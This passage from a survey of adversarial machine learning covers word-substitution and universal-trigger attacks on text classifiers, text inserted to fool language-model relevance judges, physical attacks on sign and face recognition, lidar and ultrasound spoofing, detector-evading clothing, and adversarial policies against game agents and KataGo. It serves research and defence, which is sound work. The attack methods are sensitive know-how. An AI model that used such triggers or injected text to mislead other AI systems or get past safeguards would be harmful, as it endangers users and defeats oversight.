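Jia and Liang call these question-answering systems overstable because they ignored differences that mattered, such as the one between ABC and NBC. The systems had apparently learned to look for a sentence that shares words with the question. A classifier that changes its answer when "clever" becomes "ingenious" has the opposite fault and is oversensitive to a change that should not matter. In a further test on four question-answering systems, the attacker could add any ten words, including gibberish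 built from words in the question, and the average score fell to 6.7.

### One phrase for many inputs

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short phrase that would mislead a network whatever text came after it. They started with a filler such as "the the the" and put it before each text in a batch. They used the gradient, averaged over the batch, to estimate which replacement for each word would push the predictions furthest towards the target label. They repeated this with new batches until the phrase stopped improving.

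Adding three unrelated words to positive film reviews reduced a sentiment network's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word reduced it to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%. The researchers had banned words that express a sentiment, so the attack could not work simply by adding criticism of the film.

In the inference task, putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence reduced accuracy from about 90% to below 1% for pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. The result was the same for a network the researchers had not used to find the word. They conclude that the networks exploit biases in the training data. If contradictions in the data often contain negative words, a network can learn to predict a contradiction from such a word alone.

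Some of these successes are doubtful, because a reader might also think that "nobody" makes the sentence a contradiction. That objection is weaker for "championship", which also reduced accuracy to below 1% but cannot negate anything.

The attacker needs full access to some network to find a phrase, but can then give it to anyone. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks easily detect such phrases because they are ungrammatical. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports effective phrases that read naturally, so a defender cannot rely on grammar alone. Wallace and colleagues also found phrases that made GPT-2, an early text generator, produce racist text. Some later jailbreaks use a similar gradient-guided search.

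### Whether the attacked text keeps its meaning

An attack that replaces words succeeds only if the text's correct label stays the same, and many reported successes may not meet this condition. In one case that Morris and colleagues found, TextFooler changed a classifier's prediction for a review from positive to negative by replacing "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike", but these changes arguably made the review negative.

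Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). A grammar checker found more errors after editing than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of Alzantot and colleagues' texts.

They then kept TextFooler's search but added the grammar checker and required substitutes to be much closer in meaning. People now rated the preservation of meaning at about 4, and the attack on BERT mostly failed:

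| Texts | Task | Success with original limits | Success with tighter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | Sentiment | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Short film reviews | Sentiment | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Yelp reviews | Sentiment | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Inference | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs | Inference | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Poor synonyms explain most of the difference. On short film reviews, removing the grammar check raised the attack success rate only from 10.6% to 11.6%, but removing the limit on how far a substitute's meaning could differ raised it to 52.9%. Ebrahimi and colleagues had the same difficulty when they adapted their method to words. Under strict rules for substitutes, they fooled a sentiment network on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

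The figures for tighter limits probably understate what a skilled attacker could do, because the filter uses numerical similarity scores that also exclude some good synonyms, and the attack can only swap single words. Morris and colleagues do not establish how well BERT would resist careful paraphrasing.

In the largest human study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people read reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. They correctly labelled 71.9% of the altered reviews. The researchers conclude that the other 28.1% had changed class, but participants also mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the error rate.

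The average combines very different results for different attacks. People correctly labelled 85.9% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, which was not significantly different from their accuracy on unaltered reviews. For BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to suggest replacement words, the figure was 55.4%, close to chance. A language model suggests words that fit the context, so it can replace "good" with "bad" and reverse the meaning of a review.

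This does not contradict the low ratings that Morris and colleagues report for TextFooler, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly positive. In inference, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, a small change in meaning can change the correct label. If the first sentence mentions a kid and the attack changes the second from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running", the second no longer follows. Jin and colleagues, who give this example, found in their own small check that people's labels stayed the same for 92% of film reviews but only 85% of inference pairs. On pairs of questions, where the task is to decide whether both ask the same thing, *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples correctly.

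People, too, have trouble fooling a classifier without changing a text's sentiment. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people reworded film reviews to fool a classifier. A separate group of crowdworkers judged the results, and only 58% of the rewordings that changed the classifier's label kept the original sentiment.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that participants recognised 60.3% of the altered reviews as the work of a computer. The participants had read about computer-altered text in the questionnaire, so they were probably more suspicious than ordinary readers. Suspicion matters for a false news story, which has to convince its readers, but it may not matter to a spammer who only needs to get past the filter.

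Having people check the text as part of the attack avoids much of this dispute. In Jia and Liang's experiment, people approved every added sentence, and the systems' scores still fell by more than half. The tighter version of TextFooler also left some convincing cases. In one, changing "film" to "films" switched BERT's classification of a review from negative to positive, although the review advises readers to skip the film. The weakness is real, but for word substitutions it is much smaller than the early success rates suggested.

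### Spelling correction and training on altered text

Belinkov and Bisk tested spelling correction as a defence against character edits. They ran text with natural misspellings through Google's spelling checker, accepted the first suggestion each time, and then put the corrected text into Google Translate.

| Source language | BLEU, clean text | BLEU, misspelled text | BLEU, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
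| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Spelling correction recovered less than a third of the loss in German and made results in Czech slightly worse, because the checker often suggested many possible word forms. It would not help against attacks that replace a word with a correctly spelled synonym.

Another defence is to train the network on altered text. Belinkov and Bisk found that this can help mainly with the kind of error used in training. Training a simple French translation model on keyboard typos raised its score on such typos from 4.3 to 29.8, but on natural misspellings only from 12.6 to 13.2. Mixing several kinds of artificial error works better. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on such a mixture recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German)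 of the score lost to natural errors.

Results for adversarial training are mixed. Ebrahimi and colleagues generated new character attacks throughout training, which reduced their attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3% and slightly improved accuracy on clean text. Training on random character changes reduced the success rate only to 95.6%. For synonym attacks, Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data and raised its accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues found no significant gain in a similar experiment. Alzantot and colleagues also found none, although their network learned to correctly classify almost all the attacked reviews in its training set.

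A likely reason is that a fixed set of altered texts covers very few of the possible substitutions, so the attacker can find others. Generating new attacks as the network changes makes memorising them less useful but takes more computation.

Researchers are still proposing other defences. *RTD-Guard* (2026) tries to detect words that an attacker has replaced, and *S-GBT* (2026) addresses certified robustness to word substitution.

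### Large language models as classifiers

Large language models can now label or score texts in many tasks that once needed a specially trained classifier. The older attack success rates come from BERT and earlier networks, so they are a poor guide to how often a large language model would fail. A larger model may handle synonyms and typos better but still fail when misleading text is added.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes how attacks first studied on classifiers are now used against other systems that score text. Researchers have attacked search ranking systems with synonym substitution, and have used HotFlip's gradient method to build passages that rank highly for many queries. Tamber and Lin (2025) fooled both search systems and language models used to judge relevance by inserting arbitrary or malicious text into a passage. This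 attack resembles Jia and Liang's added sentences, because the rest of the passage stays the same and the model gives the wrong weight to the addition.

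## Physical tests on cameras, lidar and microphones

A printer, changing light, a lens and a sensor each alter a pattern on a road sign before it reaches the network, whereas a text classifier receives the exact characters an attacker typed. In early tests, patterns made with standard digital methods often stopped working after a slight change of viewpoint, which suggested that these alterations might be enough protection. Researchers have since learned to design attacks that account for such changes. These attacks often succeed on research models, but results on products are much less consistent.

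### What a physical attack must survive

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulties of misleading a car as it approaches a road sign. The distance and angle keep changing, the light and weather vary, and the sign or lens may be dirty. The attacker controls the sign but not the background, so the pattern has to fit on the sign. It also has to be strong enough for a camera to record, which rules out the faintest digital changes. Printers add further errors because they cannot reproduce every colour.

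A moving car also sees the same sign many times. If its camera records 30 frames a second and a sign is in view for three seconds, the network has 90 chances to read it correctly. The car may act on a majority vote over several frames, so an attack that works in one frame out of ten will probably have no effect.

### Expectation over transformation

The standard way to plan for these changes is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary targeted attack looks for one altered image x′ to which the network gives the attacker's label y*. Athalye and colleagues instead look for the x′ with the best average result over many random views:

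maximise E over t from T of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is one possible real-world change to the picture, such as turning it, dimming it or adding noise, and T is the range of such changes with their probabilities. E is the average over T. P is the probability the network gives the attacker's label after the change. The last term measures how different the altered and original versions look from the same view, and λ sets how much that difference counts against the attack.

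Suppose pattern A gives the attacker's label a probability of 99% from the front and 1% from the side, while pattern B gives it 60% from both. The average logarithm of these probabilities is about −2.3 for A and −0.5 for B, so the method selects B. The logarithm heavily penalises any view in which the attack fails.

The attacker samples a batch of random views, averages their gradients, adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats with new views. For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface and t renders the object from a random position. Each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of points in the pattern plus a constant, so the attacker can compute the gradient through the rendering step.

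Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed an adversarially altered turtle and baseball and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. A standard ImageNet classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10. It had recognised unaltered prints every time.

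Two printed objects are a small sample. The simulated results average 83.4% across 200 combinations of object and target label, but they vary widely between combinations. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change. The average holds only for the conditions in T, so a pattern may fail in rain if the attacker left rain out.

### Stickers on stop signs

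Simulated changes can miss subtle physical effects, so Eykholt and colleagues also used photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. They minimised the average loss for the attacker's label over these pictures, plus penalties for the size of the change and for colours a printer could not match. They first optimised a change over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, to find where the sign was most vulnerable. Then they restricted the change to sticker shapes in those places and optimised it again.

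They tested the result on two classifiers they had built, one for American signs and one trained mainly on German signs. The stationary test used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). In the driving test, a phone on a car filmed the sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 miles per hour, and the researchers classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier classified a stop sign as the speed limit they had chosen.

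| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | American | 66.7% | not given |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Each perfect stationary score is therefore based on 15 pictures, and in some of them the classifier narrowly favored the speed limit sign. From 5 feet away at an angle of 45°, it gave the speed limit sign a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%.

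Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it as it did in the pictures used to design the attack. With random crops that kept most of the sign, the American classifier chose the attacker's label 70% of the time and a wrong label of any kind 90% of the time. The test left out the step of finding the sign in the scene, which a car has to do before reading it. Lu and colleagues had reported that altered signs did not fool the detectors of the time. Eykholt's group later adapted the stickers to attack the YOLO detector.

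### Faces and pedestrians

The best-known attack on face recognition uses printed spectacle frames, which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues presented in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes their method. They printed the front of the frames on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer and fixed the printout to real spectacles. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image. To find the colours, they started from a plain frame and used gradient descent to lower the loss for the target person, summed over a set of photographs of the wearer. A pattern that works on the whole set tolerates small head movements.

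Boing Boing (2016) reported that a white man wearing the frames passed as the actress Milla Jovovich with 87.87% accuracy on a recognition system that the researchers had built. Eykholt and colleagues point out that pose, distance and lighting hardly varied in these tests. A person standing at an access gate might meet those conditions, but someone walking past a street camera would not. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), the team also managed impersonation on a commercial system without knowing how it worked internally. Later designs put the pattern on face masks or medical bandages, which *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes as a natural cover.

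Attacks can use light instead of a printed object. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an attack that projected light onto faces, which researchers tested with 50 people on two open-source recognition systems and one commercial system. *Invisible Mask* (2018) used infrared light, which cameras can record but bystanders cannot see. Its success rate of over 70% is the share of searches that found a pattern infrared light could produce, not the share of live attempts that fooled a camera.

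Hiding a person from a detector is harder than altering a stop sign, because people differ in clothes, size and posture. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a square patch of about 40 cm to hold in front of the body. They pasted it onto photographs of many pedestrians, with random rotation, size, brightness and noise. The patch lowered the detector YOLOv2's score for whether a region contains any object. When they lowered the score for "person" instead, the detector tended to report some other object. One patch that lowered both scores came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

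In digital tests, the best patch reduced the share of people detected to 26.5%, compared with 87.1% for a patch of random noise. The share without a patch was 100% by definition, because the researchers used the detector's own output on the unaltered photographs as the correct answer. They also filmed people holding a printed patch and reported that it generally worked quite well if held in the right position, but they gave no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

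### Lidar, position and sound

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distance. A reflection from an object 10 metres away returns after about 67 nanoseconds, so an attacker can create a false point at that distance by sending an infrared pulse that reaches the sensor at that moment. If there are enough false points in the right arrangement, the network that interprets them may detect a vehicle. An attacker can also make real points disappear. If the sensor keeps only the strongest reflection of each pulse, a stronger false reflection replaces the true one, and the attacker can time the false reflection to appear at a distance that the software ignores.

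*Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera* (2021) reports that Petit and colleagues used infrared light to falsify a lidar's output. Yan and colleagues attacked the camera, ultrasonic sensor and radar of a Tesla Model S and made the car misjudge its distance to nearby obstacles. Training a network on altered images would not solve this problem, because the measurements are already false when they reach the network.

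A robot that navigates by camera compares distinctive features in its view with a stored map. If an attacker hangs the same poster in two corridors, the robot may match its view to the wrong corridor and continue from a false position. The error can last after the poster is out of sight, because each new position estimate starts from the previous one. Few of the attacks Liu and colleagues collected are of this kind.

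Speech recognisers have much the same weakness as image classifiers. An attacker with the network's parameters can search for a quiet sound that, when added to a recording, makes the network transcribe a chosen command while a listener still hears the original speech or music. When the recording is played aloud, the loudspeaker, the room's echoes and the microphone all distort the added sound, so the attacker has to average over many simulated rooms during the search, just as attacks on image classifiers average over viewpoints.

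Ultrasound offers a way in that does not depend on any flaw in the network. Suppose the attacker uses a spoken command m to vary the strength of a tone that is too high to hear, which gives the signal s = (1 + m) · cos(ωt). A perfect microphone would pick up only high frequencies, and a filter would remove them. A real microphone also adds a little of s², whose audible part is

(1 + m)² / 2 = 1/2 + m + m²/2

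The middle term is the command itself. The recogniser then transcribes correctly what the microphone recorded, although nobody in the room heard it.

### One garment against two kinds of camera

Engineers often combine sensors so that one can detect what another misses. If a visible-light camera and a thermal camera each miss 10% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both miss the same person only 1% of the time. An attack that works on both cameras makes them miss the same people.

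Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, made a shirt and trousers to evade detectors that use both visible and thermal images. Printed colours affect the visible image but hardly change the thermal one, whereas aluminium film changes both. They divided the clothes into 25 mm squares, each either printed fabric or film. Choosing film also determines the square's visible colour, so the visible and thermal patterns depend on each other. At each step, their program fixed the material for a random 70% of the squares and improved the colours there, while adjusting the choice of material for the rest.

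Five volunteers tested the clothes indoors and outdoors, from every side and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. The researchers took 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos. They tried detectors that combine the two images at the start, detectors that combine internal features or final predictions, and a separate detector for each camera. The table gives the share of people that each detector missed.

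| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Adversarial clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines images | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Combines internal features | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
| Combines predictions | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Visible camera only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| Thermal camera only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |

The adversarial clothes averaged 71.0%, compared with 99.6% in simulation. Ordinary clothes scored about 14% and the random pattern did no better, so the optimised design accounts for most of the 71%.

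All three combined detectors missed more people than either separate one. This may be because a combined detector produces a single confidence score, which the attacker can lower directly by using both materials at once, though the detectors also differ in other ways. With separate detectors, an operator can raise the alarm if either finds a person. Such a system would miss only the people whom both detectors miss, but it would raise more false alarms. Zhu and colleagues do not report the share of people missed by both, but it must lie between 26% and 61% if the two detectors' miss rates come from the same pairs of images.

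The test counted a person as missed when the detector's confidence was below 0.6, so a lower threshold would miss fewer people. In simulation, clothes designed for the detector that combines images hid people from the separate detectors only 1.0% of the time. A pattern optimised against all four arrangements together hid people 76% to 99% of the time from detectors not used in its design. A third sensor would help most if the clothes do not affect it, such as a lidar, which would probably still register a solid body.

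*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes aerogel clothing that looks ordinary to the eye but hides the wearer from thermal detectors. It loses much of its effect when something covers the pattern or the wearer is far away. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes black clothing with a heating layer. Above 30 °C, the outer layer becomes transparent and reveals a pattern, so the wearer can switch the attack on only when needed.

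### Published attacks against production cars

Most of these tests used deep learning models that the researchers had built or downloaded. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on commercially available cars. They borrowed or rented four cars from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. They did not say which results belong to which brand because they had agreed with the manufacturers not to.

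Wang and colleagues chose hiding attacks, which aim to stop a system from detecting a sign at all. Three such attacks had already worked physically on models other than the one used to design them: RP2 (from Eykholt's group), SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three and checked that the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals, or better, on research models. They designed each pattern using two public detectors and no information from the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs (one did both), which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign.

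They drove each car past the sign three times per combination, at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The attack failed in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in every run for the other two. RP2 and SIB each hid the stop sign from one car, with a different design detector in each case, but neither hid the speed limit sign from the same car. FTE never worked, although its original paper had reported success on an unnamed commercial vehicle.

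The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, against an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models in the original papers. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the papers mostly counted single frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past a sign. Three failures in a row are also weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would produce them in one case out of eight. But 84 failures in 90 runs leave little doubt that these patterns do not transfer reliably to production cars.

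Wang and colleagues then found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. The three cars still treated the sign as present, and kept a stop sign on the display until they had passed its position. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for at most about three seconds.

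This memory makes hiding a sign much harder. Suppose a car has m chances to detect the sign as it approaches, and the attack works at each with probability f₁, f₂ and so on. To hide a real sign, the attacker has to succeed every time, but to make a false sign appear, once is enough:

hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

If an attack has five independent chances to fool a detector and a 50% success rate at each, a hiding attack, which must succeed every time, works 3% of the time, while an appearing attack, which must succeed at least once, works 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to printed signs and research detectors that the attacker could fully access.

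| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The estimates that account for memory are probably too low. They multiply the rates as if each chance were independent, but the same sticker in the same light will tend to work or fail several times in a row. Memory also cannot explain which cars resisted, because the car without it withstood all six attacks on its stop sign and the only car fooled by an attack had it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential factor.

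The slow speed gave the cars more chances to detect the sign and store it. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but less than 5 seconds at 25 miles per hour. The same reasoning suggests that false signs are a bigger danger than hidden ones for cars with this memory. SIB's appearing attack had an estimated success rate of 64.2% on unfamiliar research models, compared with 12.4% for its hiding attack. Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on the cars.

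### Attacks on products that succeeded

Other teams have fooled commercial systems. In 2020 the security company McAfee published tests on two 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera. Its researchers first designed four stickers to fool their own classifier, and these made the camera read a 35 mph speed limit sign as 85. They then removed stickers one at a time and found that a single strip of black tape, about 2 inches long, was enough when it lengthened the middle bar of the 3. The false reading made a car with a suitable version of cruise control accelerate when the driver switched the function on. The researchers braked well before the car reached 85.

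McAfee briefly tested a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera and could not repeat the result. Its researchers called the work "highly academic at this time", but noted that many cars still had the older camera. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) quotes a company's reply that autonomous vehicles will not rely on sensing alone and will also use sources such as crowd-sourced maps. A map could correct a misread permanent sign, but when Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition, they found no mention of any source other than the camera for 12 of them.

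*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* reports that a drone projecting a picture of a traffic sign made the Mobileye 630 issue a false notification. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims that its altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving.

These successes are consistent with the 28 failures, because the attackers had different goals and different access. McAfee's researchers made the camera misread a sign, and the drone made a sign appear where there was none, so neither attack had to stop the car from ever detecting a sign. McAfee's researchers could also watch the target car's display and keep adjusting the sign until the simplest version worked, while Wang and colleagues used patterns designed elsewhere and did not adjust them to the cars. An attacker who rents the same model of car as the victim's could do what McAfee did, so the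 6.7% success rate for ready-made patterns probably understates what a patient attacker could achieve against a particular car.

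## Simulated attacks on learned control policies

A control policy has to keep acting after a mistake, and each action changes what it observes next, whereas most tests on road signs end once the car has read or missed the sign. Researchers have studied the consequences of a policy's mistakes mainly in video games, board games and robot simulators, where they can repeat a whole task thousands of times.

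### How a policy differs from a classifier

A policy trained on rewards has no correct action listed for each step, unlike a labelled photograph, which has one correct answer. Changing the policy's action therefore helps the attacker only if it reduces the reward. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the attacker can also choose which steps to attack. Each step can be attacked or left alone, so an episode of 50 steps allows 2⁵⁰ patterns of attack, or about 10¹⁵.

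Small error rates also add up. Suppose an attack gives a robot a 2% chance of a fatal error, such as dropping a glass, at each step. Over 50 independent steps, the chance of failure is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%, although the robot avoids a fatal error 98% of the time at any one step.

Real steps are not independent. A small error can leave the arm in a position that its training hardly covered, which makes the next error more likely. If the risk of an error at each step rises from 2% to 4% halfway through, the chance of failure is about 78%. Errors can also cluster in a few runs, as they probably do with stickers on road signs. If an attack works at every step in 2% of runs and at no step in the others, only 2% of runs fail. A policy can also recover from many errors, for instance by correcting its aim from the next camera image. Measuring how often the robot fails therefore requires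 tests of whole episodes.

### Where an attacker can enter

An attacker can interfere at several points in the loop between a policy and its environment. For a robot that carries boxes, they are:

- **Observations.** The attacker falsifies a camera image or a joint reading.
- **Actions.** The attacker alters a command after the policy has chosen it, so the arm moves wrongly even though the policy chose well.
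- **Rewards.** The attacker alters the scores during training, and the policy learns the wrong goal. Schott and colleagues set these attacks aside because a finished policy no longer uses rewards.
- **Dynamics.** The attacker changes how the world responds, for example by making the floor slippery or a box heavier.
- **Other agents.** A person or another robot moves in a way that makes the policy fail, using only abilities that anyone in the same space would have.

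### Changing what a game player observes

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the policies with three algorithms and altered every frame with the fast gradient sign method, using the policy's preferred action in place of a correct label.

Changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more in many cases. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the altered frame in that format would erase the change. An attacker would therefore need access to the numbers inside the program.

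Concentrating the same total change on a few pixels did even more damage. The network's input has 28,224 values (four frames of 84 × 84 pixels), so changing each by 0.001 equals switching about 28 pixels from black to white. In Pong, a table tennis game, one attack added a false ball below the real one.

Attacks computed on one policy also worked, though less well, on other policies trained for the same game. They were weaker still when the other policy was trained with a different algorithm. Policies trained with DQN, which estimates the future reward of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate, were generally more vulnerable than those trained with the other two algorithms, TRPO and A3C.

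Lin and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs to alter every frame. In Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away but loses the point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. They measured how much each moment matters by the gap between the policy's most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = highest action probability − lowest action probability

The attack is used only when the gap between the policy's highest and lowest action probabilities passes a threshold, and it pushes the policy towards the least probable action. If the policy gives "up" a probability of 90%, "stay" 8% and "down" 2%, the gap is 0.88. If the probabilities are 35%, 33% and 32%, the gap is 0.03.

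Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them. Lin and colleagues did not compare this with attacks on a randomly chosen 25%, so it is unclear how much the timing contributed. A badly trained policy can be confident at the wrong moments, so attacking it might require a different measure of each step's importance.

They also tried to steer the player to a chosen state:

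1. Use a model that predicts video frames to estimate where 2,000 sequences of actions would lead. Keep the 400 that end closest to the target, generate similar sequences and repeat.
2. Alter the current frame so that the policy takes the first action of the best sequence.
3. Once the game has moved on, plan again from the new state.

In three of the five games, this attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. It worked less well in the other two, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted poorly. The researchers produced the targets by playing random actions, so every target was reachable and few were likely to be disastrous for the player.

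### Opponents that win by moving strangely

An attacker usually cannot edit another robot's sensor readings. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) therefore let the attacker control only an opponent's body in simulated two-player games between humanoid robots. Each robot observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

The policies under attack had learned through self-play, in which a policy trains against copies or earlier versions of its opponents. Gleave and colleagues kept each victim policy fixed and trained a new opponent against it, rewarding the opponent for winning and penalizing it for losing or drawing. Because the victim no longer changed, it was effectively part of the environment, so finding an opponent to beat it became an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker needed no access to the victim's parameters. Training the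 opponent took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
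|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Unable to observe the blocker's position | 78% | about 1% |
| Retrained against both blockers | 57% | about 10% |

The second row is the best evidence of how the attack works. Hiding the blocker's position made the runner worse against a normal opponent but almost immune to the adversarial one, so the adversary must have won by affecting what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough. But in a penalty shoot-out, goalkeepers that behaved in these ways won as often as 30% to 50% of the time, so those kickers were fragile even without an optimised attack.

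Results were weaker in sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of bouts, less than the best normal opponents did. The attack did even worse when four-legged "ants" replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary controls fewer of the victim's inputs (15 instead of 24), but an ant is also harder to topple.

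Retraining the runner protected it only from the opponent used in the retraining. When Gleave and colleagues ran the attack again, new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. These adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner. Tripping is a more ordinary way to win, so retraining may have removed the original kind of confusion without making the runner hard to beat.

Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar weakness in a much simpler world. A simulated robot had to put two boxes on a cart while a simulated human walked on the other side of a road that neither could cross. The robot received the exact positions of everything, so it could not misperceive the scene, and the human's position was irrelevant to the task. Yet when an adversarial human loitered near a corner, the robot could freeze on its way to the second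 box until time ran out. In the worst case, its average score fell by 126%, to below zero, which was possible because every step carried a small penalty. Some adversaries also worked on robots they had not trained against.

The robots had trained with a human who took random single steps and so covered little ground. When Lim and Soh trained robots with a human who walked further in each direction, the adversaries had almost no effect. Lim and Soh do not state whether they trained new adversaries against these robots. If they did not, the result shows only that the robots resisted the old attacks, as the retrained runner had.

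### Beating a superhuman Go program

The humanoids were not especially skilled, so a better policy might have resisted. Lin and colleagues had suggested that stronger players may be more robust, because A3C plays Atari games better than DQN and withstood their attacks better in most games. The board game Go provides a much harder test. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. (They are a different team from the one that tested road signs on production cars.)

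KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. They trained an adversary against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

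The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. With a simple rule against early passing, KataGo won all 1,000 games against it.

The second adversary found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search visits per move. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 36 of 50 games (72%). More search therefore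 lowers the adversary's win rate, but by far too little to be a practical defence.

The adversary beats KataGo but plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Self-play can miss such a weakness because the program trains against opponents that share the weakness and are unlikely to exploit it.

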